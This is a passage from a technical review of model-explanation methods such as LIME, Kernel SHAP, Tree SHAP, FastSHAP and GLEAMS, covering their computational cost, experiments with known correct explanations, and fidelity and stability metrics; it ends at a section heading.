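Timings also depend on the black box. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) finds interactions between words with about a tenth of the queries that its predecessor, SPEX, needs. It ran only about three times faster with a small language model and five times faster with a larger model for images and text, because it spends more time on its own calculations. That extra time matters less when each query is slow.

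Query counts avoid most of these problems, but queries can differ in size. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, measure how much each sentence of a document contributed to a language model's answer by deleting the sentence and recalculating the probability of the answer. For 100 sentences in ten paragraphs, this takes 100 queries. Their shortcut first deletes whole paragraphs (10 queries), keeps the two most important ones, and then deletes the sentences in those two (20 queries). This reduces the number of queries by a factor of 3.3 but the computation by a factor of nearly 8, because each of the last 20 queries contains only a fifth of the text. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs the number and size of their queries, and the methods' own computing time on the same hardware.

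### When exact Shapley values are practical

Each of the $2^M$ subsets of $M$ features has a non-zero weight in every feature's Shapley value. If a method skips even one subset, it can't determine the exact values for an arbitrary black box, because the prediction for that subset could be anything. An exact calculation that relies on queries alone therefore needs every subset, which means 1,048,576 subsets for 20 features and over a billion for 30. With only 12 features and a single reference point, it takes 4,096 queries, fewer than LIME's default.

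With more features, an exact calculation has to exploit the form of the model. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the features are independent, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average prediction. Their proof groups the subsets by size. Suppose $n$ on-off features are on with probabilities $p_j$, and let $v_k$ be the sum of the average predictions over all ways of fixing $k$ features to "on". Raising every probability to $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$ gives a new average prediction $E_z$, and

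$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k=(1+z)^n E_z.$$

For $f=x_1x_2$ with both probabilities at ½, the right-hand side is $(½+z)^2=¼+z+z^2$, so $v_0=¼$, $v_1=1$ and $v_2=1$. In general, $n+1$ values of $z$ give enough equations to find every $v_k$. Repeating this with one feature fixed on and then off gives that feature's Shapley value without enumerating the subsets.

The average prediction is easy to compute for linear regression and for decision trees, where it is the sum of each leaf's prediction times the probability of reaching that leaf. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing it is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all solutions of a large logical puzzle, and no known algorithm is always fast for them. Shapley values are hard to compute for logistic regression's probabilities, even though people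 can read the model's formula directly. Its log-odds are a linear function of the features, so their Shapley values are easy to compute.

Real features are rarely independent, and then the treatment of unknown features matters. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared two approaches. One fills in unknown features from reference data regardless of the known ones, as Kernel SHAP usually does. The other averages only over cases that match the known features. With a dataset as the reference, their results are:

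| Model | Filling in regardless of known features | Averaging over matching cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, sums of trees | Fast | Hard |
| Trees that vote for a class | Hard | Hard |

Computing Shapley values is provably hard for neural networks in several settings, even with a single reference point. It is easier for a sum of trees than for a majority vote of trees. Shapley values are additive, so an algorithm can explain each tree in a sum separately and add the results, but it can't do this for a majority vote because the vote isn't a sum of the trees' outputs.

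*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, if their width and sparsity are fixed. The hardness results concern exact values in the worst case, so they don't rule out good approximations for a particular network.

### How Tree SHAP gets its speed

Tree SHAP, the algorithm in TreeExplainer, computes exact Shapley values for sums of trees. It can do this because a tree is a sum of functions, one per leaf, each equal to the leaf's value for inputs that reach it and zero for all others. The tree's Shapley values are the sums of its leaves' Shapley values, by additivity. Features that don't appear on a leaf's path have a Shapley value of zero for that leaf, by the dummy axiom. The calculation for a leaf six splits deep therefore involves at most 64 subsets of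 features, even if the data have 333 features. Tree SHAP is more efficient than going through these subsets one by one.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used Tree SHAP on kidney disease data with 333 features. They estimate that a model-agnostic method would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute attributions with little noise, and over three years to compute interactions between pairs of features. Tree SHAP is several orders of magnitude faster on moderately sized models and has no sampling noise.

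Tree SHAP's speed depends on reading every threshold and leaf value in the model, so it is not model-agnostic. Yang notes that it can still take up most of the computing time in industrial systems with millions of rows.

### Fewer queries, noisier explanations

The simplest way to save time with LIME or Kernel SHAP is to use fewer samples. Suppose each feature is on in half of the samples, all samples have equal weight, and the linear surrogate misses the black box by a typical amount $\sigma$. With $m$ samples, and $m$ much larger than the number of features, the standard error of a coefficient is about $2\sigma/\sqrt m$. For $\sigma=0.2$ and a feature whose true coefficient is 0.02:

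| Queries | Standard error | Chance that the coefficient has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 31% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.02% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many queries. With 100 queries, a coefficient of 0.2 would have the right sign almost every time, so a user who only wants the most important features can use far fewer queries. More queries do not help if the surrogate has the wrong form. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, the fidelity of a linear surrogate levelled off as the number of queries grew, while that of boosted trees, which can represent interactions, continued to improve.

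A better estimator can also reduce noise without extra queries. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit boosted trees $g$ to the black box's predictions $v$ on a sample of feature subsets. They compute the trees' Shapley values exactly and then add an estimate of the error:

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g).$$

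If the trees fit well, the second term is small and so is its noise. This brings much of the speed of tree methods to explaining any black box, and the correction means the estimate still describes the black box instead of the trees.

With 40 queries per feature on eight datasets, the tree-based method of Witter and colleagues had a mean squared relative error of 0.00014, compared with 0.00088 for Kernel SHAP. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 1.2% and 3%. If Kernel SHAP's squared error falls in proportion to the number of queries, it would need about 6.5 times as many to match that accuracy. With very few queries, though, the trees fit poorly and Kernel SHAP is more accurate. The most accurate version of the tree-based method fits ten sets of trees. A simpler version with the same number of queries runs 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, and Witter and colleagues recommend it when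 running time matters most.

### FastSHAP: training a network to explain

Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for every prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a neural network that takes an input and outputs all its Shapley values at once. Training minimises Kernel SHAP's squared error over many inputs together:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=E_{x,z'}\left[\left(v_x(z')-v_x(0)-\sum_i z'_i\,\phi_i(x;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

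where $z'$ is a random row of ones and zeros drawn according to Kernel SHAP's weights, $v_x(z')$ is the prediction with only the features marked 1 known, and $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the network's attribution for feature $i$. The training data don't need to include any Shapley values, which would be expensive to compute.

Jethani and colleagues timed the method on two image datasets, dividing each picture into 196 patches:

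| Minutes | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with Kernel SHAP | 454 | 1,090 |

FastSHAP therefore saves time after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. A company that explains 1,000 images a month and replaces its model every month would lose time with FastSHAP on CIFAR-10 but save time on Imagenette. If the network's internals are available, FastSHAP is harder to justify on speed alone. GradCAM, a gradient-based method, took 0.38 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and needs no training, so FastSHAP would have to explain about two million images before its total time matched GradCAM's.

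Whether FastSHAP is less faithful than Kernel SHAP depends on the test. Jethani and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with a version of Kernel SHAP that treats missing patches in the same way. They removed the highest-ranked patches step by step and measured how often a separate network still gave the original label. Averaged over all steps, the rate was 0.42 for FastSHAP and 0.54 for this Kernel SHAP (lower is better). When they kept only the highest-ranked patches, the rates were 0.78 and 0.86 (higher is better).

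On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy, measured against nearly exact Shapley values. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500. With more evaluations, sampling is more accurate than FastSHAP, because its error keeps falling while FastSHAP's is fixed after training. FastSHAP suits a service that explains every prediction, but a disputed decision may justify the extra queries that sampling needs.

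### GLEAMS: one surrogate for local and global explanations

FastSHAP's explainer is a neural network that nobody can read, whereas *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) builds a readable surrogate. It spreads points evenly over the whole input space, queries the black box at each one, and uses a tree to divide the space into boxes, each with its own linear model. It stops splitting a box when the box's linear model reaches an R² of 0.95 or the box contains too few points.

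To explain a case, GLEAMS finds its box and reads off the coefficients, without any new queries. Unlike LIME, it also states the region to which the explanation applies. For a global explanation, it averages the absolute coefficients, weighting each box by its volume:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{V}\sum_R V_R\left|\beta_j^R\right|,$$

where $V_R$ is the volume of box $R$ and $V$ the total volume. For $f(x)=|x|$ between −1 and 1, the slopes in the two halves are −1 and 1. Their plain average is 0, but $I$ is 1, which correctly shows that the feature matters.

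Running GLEAMS took about five minutes on each of three datasets. Visani and colleagues describe the quality of its explanations as comparable to that of other methods, but their results are mixed. One test measured the rank correlation between the size of the attributions and each feature's effect on the prediction error within a box. For neural networks, the results were:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | GLEAMS |
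|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| House prices | 0.63 | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Visani and colleagues attribute the two poor results to the larger number of features and think that more initial queries would help. The number of queries required could grow quickly as features are added. A grid with only four values per feature has 64 points for three features and over a million for ten. GLEAMS has to cover the same space, although it doesn't use a grid. It also requires every feature to be continuous. Both limits matter for credit scoring, the field for which Visani (2023) first developed GLEAMS in *Meaningful Insights*. Banking data usually have a few dozen features, some of them categorical, such as the purpose of a loan.

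### Cheaper proxies for large language models

With large language models, every query costs money. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 altered prompts per explanation. At that rate, explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100.

They therefore ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on a smaller, cheaper language model as a proxy and used the results to explain the expensive one. This is risky because the explanation describes a different model, so they added two checks. Before using a proxy for a task, they compare its explanations with direct ones on up to 50 inputs, and accept it only if a statistical test indicates that its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the direct ones. Then, for each new input, the two models must give the same answer. If they don't, the expensive model is used for the explanation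 instead of the proxy.

Proxy explanations reached over 90% of the fidelity of direct ones and cost 88% less. The saving varied a lot between tasks. For GPT-4o and LIME, the cost fell by a factor of 8.7 to 14.2 on film review sentiment, but only 3.4 to 5.6 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Disagreement between the proxy and the model being explained limits the saving. If they differ on 15% of questions, even a free proxy can't reduce the cost by more than a factor of 1/0.15, or 6.7. The higher figures come from proxies run on local hardware and seem to count those queries as free, since the figures are nearly the same for GPT-4o and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini.

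The second check is weak evidence about any single explanation. Two models can base the same answer on different words, and only queries to the expensive model would reveal this. Proxies are safer for tasks where users can check the outcome. Liu and colleagues used proxies to find and remove misleading examples from GPT-4o's prompts, which raised its accuracy on film reviews from below 80% to 94.0%. Direct explanations raised it to 94.2%, and removing examples at random raised it to 87.1%.

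Long documents are harder to explain. A contract of 6,000 words has 6,000 possible coefficients, and 1,000 queries can't determine them all. In *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), LIME with 1,000 queries scored 0 on a test that deletes the highest-ranked words and measures the effect on the answer. A proxy explanation also scored 0, even with 10,000 queries that each took less computation.

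Focus-LIME uses the proxy only to select the most relevant paragraphs and then sentences. LIME then varies the words in those sentences and queries the expensive model, leaving the rest of the document unchanged. With GPT-4o as the expensive model, this scored 0.48 on legal contracts, compared with 0.49 when GPT-4o also made the selection. The final attributions come from the model that users want to understand, but they can't include a passage that the proxy wrongly discarded.

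AttriBoT combines similar shortcuts with reuse of the model's intermediate results, and achieves speedups of more than 300 times. But it requires the probability of a given answer, and reusing intermediate results requires access to the model's internals. ProxySPEX requires neither a second language model nor access to internals. Its "proxy" is a set of boosted trees fitted to the target model's outputs, which makes it a surrogate in the usual sense. SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a text with 100 features, so a tenfold reduction brings ProxySPEX to about 2,000. That is twice as many as Liu and colleagues used for LIME, but the explanation also covers interactions, such as the one between "not" and "bad".

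## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

An incorrect explanation of a real black box is hard to notice because nobody knows the correct one. Researchers therefore also test explanation methods where they know which features matter and by how much. They either explain a glass-box model or generate artificial data from their own formula, then compare each method's explanation with the known answer.

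### Truth about the data and truth about the model

The two designs can give different answers. Suppose a researcher generates insurance claims from age and mileage alone, adds five irrelevant features and trains a neural network on the data. If the network learns a chance pattern in one of the irrelevant features, an explanation that mentions this feature describes the network correctly but not the formula. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw this distinction and hold that an explanation should describe the model, including its mistakes. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that researchers can trust answers derived from synthetic data only when they pair the data with handcrafted models, since a trained model may not follow the formula.

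Glass-box models avoid this problem because researchers can read the correct explanation from the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way in 2016 by measuring how many of the features a glass-box model used also appeared in LIME's explanation.

### Four methods on 35 glass-box models

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, trained 35 glass-box models on 14 tabular datasets. They used decision trees on all 14, logistic regression and naive Bayes on the seven classification datasets, and linear regression on the other seven. They then explained individual predictions with four methods:

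- LIME
- SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP
- LINDA-BN, which fits a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which) around the case
- ACV, which fits a random forest to the whole black box and looks for the smallest set of features that is enough to keep the prediction

For a decision tree, the true features were those on the case's path. For linear and logistic regression, they were the features whose coefficients lay in the top 5% of the range from the smallest to the largest absolute coefficient. Velmurugan and colleagues used the same 5% rule to select features from LIME's and SHAP's attributions. Precision here is the share of selected features that were true features, and recall is the share of true features that the method selected. Averaging their results over the datasets gives:

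| Model | LIME precision | SHAP precision | LIME recall | SHAP recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Linear regression | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

LIME did better on the two regression models and SHAP on naive Bayes. Velmurugan and colleagues conclude that model-agnostic methods can run on any model but do not explain all models equally well, so choosing a method may take expert knowledge. They used different SHAP algorithms for different models, including Tree SHAP for trees and another for linear models, so the table does not show how Kernel SHAP would have performed.

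They attribute LIME's uneven results to linearity and to the types of variable. A linear surrogate suits a linear model, but not the curved relationships in their version of naive Bayes, which assumes normally distributed features. The type of variable clearly mattered for linear regression, where LIME's precision was 1.00 on the two datasets with only discrete features, but 0.40 and 0.43 on the two with only continuous ones. The naive Bayes results do not fit this pattern. LIME's precision was only 0.06 on a mushroom dataset with no continuous features, but 0.41 to 0.81 on the three datasets with only continuous ones.

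The low recall on decision trees results partly from the 5% rule. If a path uses five features and one attribution is much larger than the rest, the rule selects only one feature and recall cannot exceed 20%, even if every attribution is correct. The ranking treated as correct for naive Bayes is also questionable. Velmurugan and colleagues ranked features by the difference between their likelihoods under the two classes, but naive Bayes multiplies likelihoods, so a feature's effect on the odds depends on their ratio. Likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6 differ by 0.3 and change the odds by a factor of 1.5, while likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.001 differ by only 0.019 but change the odds by a factor of 20.

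LINDA-BN often selected most of the features. For logistic regression on the mushroom data, this gave it a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.01. ACV had a precision of zero on three of the seven linear regressions, although Velmurugan and colleagues had tuned its random forest to reproduce the models' predictions well. High fidelity to the predictions therefore did not ensure that ACV identified the right features. Velmurugan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method was designed to produce attributions, so these results are weak evidence of how well the methods serve their intended uses.

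### How the definition of a contribution decides the winner

SHAP scored low on linear regression because Velmurugan and colleagues compared its Shapley values with the size of the coefficients alone, whereas a linear model's Shapley values also depend on how far each feature is from its average. Suppose 2% of drivers own a sports car, which has a coefficient of 5, and half live in a city, which has a coefficient of 1. For a driver who doesn't own a sports car or live in a city, the Shapley values are 5 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.1 and 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5. City living therefore ranks first by Shapley value, even though owning a sports car has the larger coefficient. Both rankings are correct, because the coefficients measure the effect of having each feature, while the Shapley values measure the effect of this driver's difference from the average.

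In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) consider raw coefficients the wrong standard for both LIME and SHAP. They used models that are sums of separate terms, and defined a feature's true contribution as the value of its term for the case being explained. For LIME, they undid the rescaling of the data and then multiplied the coefficients by the feature values. For SHAP, they added the average contributions back to the values. If a term combined two features, they compared it with the sum of those features' attributions.

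On three tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was then between 0.000 and 0.003, and LIME's error was between 0.06 and 0.95. Error was measured as cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are proportional. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) found a similar contrast in one explanation of a logistic regression on medical text. SHAP's top features matched the model's own almost exactly, while LIME's list included only two of the model's top features.

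Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a neural network on three features with values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. They used a third definition of a feature's true importance, the change in the network's output when that feature falls by one step. This definition works for a trained network as well as a glass-box model. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true importance, gradients scored 0.98, LORE 0.78, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

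| Study | Definition of the true contribution | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| Velmurugan and colleagues, linear and logistic regression | Size of the coefficient | LIME |
| Carmichael and Scheirer | Value of the feature's term in the sum | SHAP |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tabular data | Change in output after a step of 0.01 | Gradients |

The last two results are nearly true by definition. In a sum without interactions, a feature's Shapley value is its term minus the term's average, so SHAP's tiny errors mainly confirm that the software works. Similarly, the effect of a very small step is almost the same as a slope. Such experiments can reveal programming errors and poor approximations, but not which definition a user needs.

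Comparing one method's results across conditions is more informative, because the definition stays the same. Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 formulas and found that every method's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and order of interactions. LIME's averages are less reliable than the others because it explained only 39% of the formulas, partly because it queried inputs for which some formulas are undefined, such as those that require the logarithm of a negative number. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that the type of data matters too. On time series with up to 1,251 points, Kernel SHAP's similarity fell to 0.007, while LIME's was 0.44. They suggest that Kernel SHAP did badly because it treated every point in time as an independent feature.

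### From simple models to real black boxes

Velmurugan and colleagues warn that a method that explains a simple model well may not explain a complicated one well. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that does badly on models that are sums of terms should not be expected to explain an ordinary neural network, which has more interactions. This inference is plausible but not certain, because difficulty depends on more than size. In their experiments, LIME's error on housing data was 0.71 for a model made of smooth curves and 0.18 for a sum of small neural networks. The order was the same on the other two tabular datasets. A local linear surrogate could also have more trouble with the abrupt steps of a small tree than with a large network whose output changes gradually.

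The best compromise is probably a test model that resembles the black box in the respects that matter to the explanation method, such as interactions, correlated features and the mix of variable types. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) offers a benchmark of this kind, with a known attribution for every case in linear, nonlinear and interaction settings. It also introduces an attribution method, which gave the least weight to irrelevant features on all of the benchmark's datasets. Independent tests of the method would be stronger evidence.

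### Noise, correlation and irrelevant features

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, studied how the data affect explanations of tree models. They created 24 datasets with two features each. In half, the class depended on whether exactly one feature was "on", so both features were necessary. In the other half, the class was the opposite of the first feature, and the second was irrelevant. They combined four levels of correlation between the features (0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1) with three levels of noise (0%, 25% or 50% of the labels reversed).

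They compared LIME, a simpler local surrogate, three versions of SHAP, and Tree Interpreter, which divides a tree's prediction into one contribution per feature. LIME and the simpler surrogate gave the two features similar importance throughout, and so overestimated the irrelevant one. These two methods were also the least affected by noise and correlation. This is a doubtful advantage, because a method that always assigned half the importance to each feature would not be affected at all. Noise affected Tree Interpreter most. The three SHAP versions gave nearly identical explanations, which were on average the furthest from the assumed truth.

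The importances assumed to be true describe the data more than the models. When the second feature was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first, Ayad and colleagues set the true importances at 1 and 0.9, or 53% and 47% after scaling. Yet the decision tree they trained on the noise-free version of these data was perfectly accurate and used only the first feature. A method that correctly gave the second feature no importance would have scored badly.

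The noisiest datasets have a similar problem. Reversing each label with a probability of 50% makes the labels random, so a tree can learn only chance patterns. On one of these datasets, the tree relied entirely on the irrelevant feature, and a faithful explanation would have to show this.

SHAP's distance from the assumed truth is therefore weak evidence against the method. The evidence that LIME assigns importance to irrelevant features is stronger, because on the datasets without noise or correlation, the same feature matters in both the formula and the tree. Ayad and colleagues advise against LIME for data with irrelevant variables, and against Tree Interpreter for very noisy data. They also list class imbalance among the properties they studied, and all four of their real datasets are imbalanced, but they report no comparison in which only the balance changed, so its effect is still unknown.

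### Rebuilding a black box from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compare methods without a list of true contributions. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. Researchers also run this kind of test with people, who try to predict a model's output after seeing an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer replace the person with a fixed formula:

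$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j),$$

where $c_j$ is a curve that gives the effect of feature $j$ at each of its values, and $\alpha_0$ sets the average level. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) supply such curves directly. For SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer sort the explained training cases into 20 bins by the value of a feature, average the feature's attributions in each bin, and connect the averages. For LIME, they first multiply each coefficient by the distance between the feature's value and its average, and then do the same.

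The score is the R² of $g$ against the black box's predictions on held-out data. The curves have a weight of 1 in the formula, so it cannot compensate for a poor explanation. A flexible model trained on the curves could, because it could learn things that the explanation did not contain.

### Why partial dependence is optimal for independent features

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves approximates the black box with the smallest average squared error of any sum of single-feature functions.

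The proof splits the black box into its average, one function per feature, and interaction terms. When the features are independent, fixing one doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the partial dependence at $v$ is the average prediction among cases with $x_j=v$, and the centred curve is exactly the function for feature $j$. The interaction terms average to zero at every value of any single feature, so they are uncorrelated with every additive function, and no sum of curves can capture any part of them.

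Suppose $f=x_1+x_1x_2$, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with slope 1 and the curve for $x_2$ is flat, so their sum is $x_1$, which accounts for half of the variance of $f$. The other half comes from the product $x_1x_2$, which no additive explanation can recover.

The theorem no longer applies when features are correlated. For example, let $f=x_1x_2$, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Both partial dependence curves are flat, so the rebuilt predictor has an R² of 0. But cases with a large $x_1$ also tend to have a large $x_2$, so a sum of squares can approximate the product. The best additive function has an R² of $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$, which is 0.64 for $\rho=0.5$.

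SHAP recovers most of this. If unknown features take their values from the whole dataset, each feature's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(x_1x_2-\rho)$. Among cases with a given $x_1$, the average of $x_2$ is $\rho x_1$, so the binned SHAP curve is $\tfrac12\rho(x_1^2-1)$. Adding the two curves gives

$$R^2=1-\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{1+\rho^2},$$

or 0.55 for $\rho=0.5$. SHAP beats partial dependence here because the binning takes place over real cases, in which the features vary together.

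The theorem also implies that fitting a separate weight to each curve cannot help when the features are independent and the sample is large. Selbæk and Hammer tested this on artificial data. With independent features, fitted weights changed the R² of partial dependence by no more than 0.4% for boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and lowered it by 1.5% to 4.1% for random forests. With a correlation of 0.85, fitted weights raised R² by 59% for neural networks but only 3.9% for random forests. A large gain therefore suggests that the features are dependent, but the size of the gain is not comparable between types of model.

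### Results on real data

The full study covers 13 real datasets, 9 artificial designs and the same four families of black box, with 20 random splits into training and test data. The average R² on the real datasets was:

| Method | Curves added without fitting | With fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

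Without fitting, SHAP led partial dependence by 0.096 and was ahead on 12 of the 13 datasets. On the five artificial designs with independent features, SHAP was slightly behind every time, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends on whether the features are dependent, as they almost always are in real tables.

Most of SHAP's lead comes from the scale of the curves, since the lead shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018 once each curve has a fitted weight. LIME gains even more from fitting because its internal regression shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so its curves often have roughly the right shape but are too flat. This matters little to a user who only wants to know whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, but it could badly mislead one who wants to know by how much.

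To check whether the binning alone could account for SHAP's success, Selbæk and Hammer binned the black box's own predictions, without using any explanation method. With fitted weights, this control scored 0.781, below SHAP and both kinds of curve, so SHAP's attributions do add information. But they ran the control only with fitted weights, where SHAP's lead is small, so it does not show how much of the original 0.096 comes from the binning.

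They also left out one real dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for a support vector machine. Including it would probably have increased SHAP's lead.

These real datasets have no known correct explanation. The scores measure fidelity, which is how closely a rebuilt predictor matches the black box's output. A rebuilt predictor can match that output while dividing the credit wrongly among the features. For instance, if two features are identical, moving all the credit from one to the other changes no prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer measured both how well each method's contributions added up to the prediction and how close they were to the true contributions. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across their datasets and models.

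The additive formula also leaves out information that an explanation gives about a single case. For $f=x_1x_2$ with independent features and an average prediction of 0, the Shapley values of each case add up exactly to its prediction, but the binned curves are flat and the rebuilt predictor scores 0. The test is therefore more useful for someone who wants an overview of a model than for a customer who wants an explanation of one decision.

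### Damaging explanations to test the metrics

Researchers can also use a known answer to test the metrics that score explanations. They only need to know that one version of an explanation is worse than another, even if they don't know the perfect one. Selbæk and Hammer took the curves from each method and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own. In another version, they shuffled each curve's values, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. They then counted how often each metric rated the intact explanation as better. Choosing at random would be right half of the time.

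| Metric | What it measures | Least noise | Most noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether features with large attributions change the output most when set to their averages | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictor | R² against the black box | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes after small changes to the input | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
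| Infidelity | Error in predicting the output's response to random changes | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | How unequal the attributions are | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | How widely the attributions are spread over the features | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity detected noise but gave the shuffled explanation the better score in about two thirds of the comparisons. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because it mostly reflects the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Complexity and sparseness gave the damaged explanation the better score at every level. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and noise tends to inflate some attributions relative to others. An explanation that attributed the whole prediction to one irrelevant feature would have a perfect complexity score. These two metrics can still help to judge how easy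 an explanation is to read, but a good score is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their own metric is the best, since its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of faithfulness correlation. They also point out that the test may favour their metric, because they damaged the curves from which it builds its predictor.

The kind of damage also matters for max-sensitivity. Noise and shuffling both make a curve jagged, so small changes in the input produce large changes in the explanation. Reversing the sign of every attribution would leave the curves equally smooth and would not change max-sensitivity, complexity or sparseness. This mistake is easy to make with LIME's software. For regression models, it stores the coefficients under one label and a copy with reversed signs under another, and Selbæk and Hammer found that the obvious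 choice of label inverts every explanation. The error shows up in their rebuilt predictor, whose R² falls below zero.

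## Fidelity and stability measured on models without a known explanation

Most black boxes have no known correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can still test whether a surrogate reproduces the black box's predictions, whether the features it ranks highest affect those predictions, and whether the explanation stays the same when they rerun the method or alter the input slightly. These tests work on any black box that accepts queries.

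### How each score works

Local fidelity usually means the R² defined earlier, calculated on altered inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from the neighbourhood of the case. Some researchers use the root mean squared error (RMSE) instead:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g(z_i)-f(z_i)\right)^2}.$$

A surrogate can score well on RMSE and poorly on R². If the black box gives almost the same prediction throughout the neighbourhood, a surrogate that always returns the black box's average prediction there has an RMSE near 0 but an R² of 0.

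A removal test replaces the $k$ features with the largest attributions by neutral values, such as their averages, and queries the black box again. If $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered case, the relative change in the prediction is

$$\Delta_k(x)=\frac{\left|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})\right|}{|f(x)|}.$$

A large change in the prediction after removing a few features suggests that the explanation method has found features the black box relies on. The faithfulness metric in the software toolkit AIX360 removes one feature at a time and measures the correlation between the attributions and the resulting drops in the prediction.

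To measure stability across reruns, researchers explain the same case $R$ times with different random seeds and compare the resulting lists of attributions $E_1,\dots,E_R$ in pairs:

$$\text{stability}(x)=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\cos(E_r,E_s),\qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 if two lists are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposite. For small changes to the input, a common score is the largest change in the explanation per unit of distance,

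$$L_x=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

where lower is better. Regularity is a gentler version. It is the average cosine between the explanation of a case and the explanations of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the real data.

Stability scores that compare explanations before and after a change in the input depend on the black box as well as the method. For $f(x)=|x|$, the slope is −1 at $x=-0.01$ and 1 at $x=0.01$. A method that reports both slopes correctly has an $L_x$ of at least 2/0.02 = 100 and a cosine of −1 between the two explanations. Rerun stability does not have this problem, because neither the input nor the black box changes between runs.

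Suppose a method gives every customer of an insurer the same explanation, with 1 for the postcode and 0 for every other feature. Its stability and regularity are both 1 and its $L_x$ is 0, which are the best possible scores. The explanation is useless because it would be the same for any black box. A stability score therefore means little without a fidelity score for the same explanations.

### The benchmark by Bodria and colleagues

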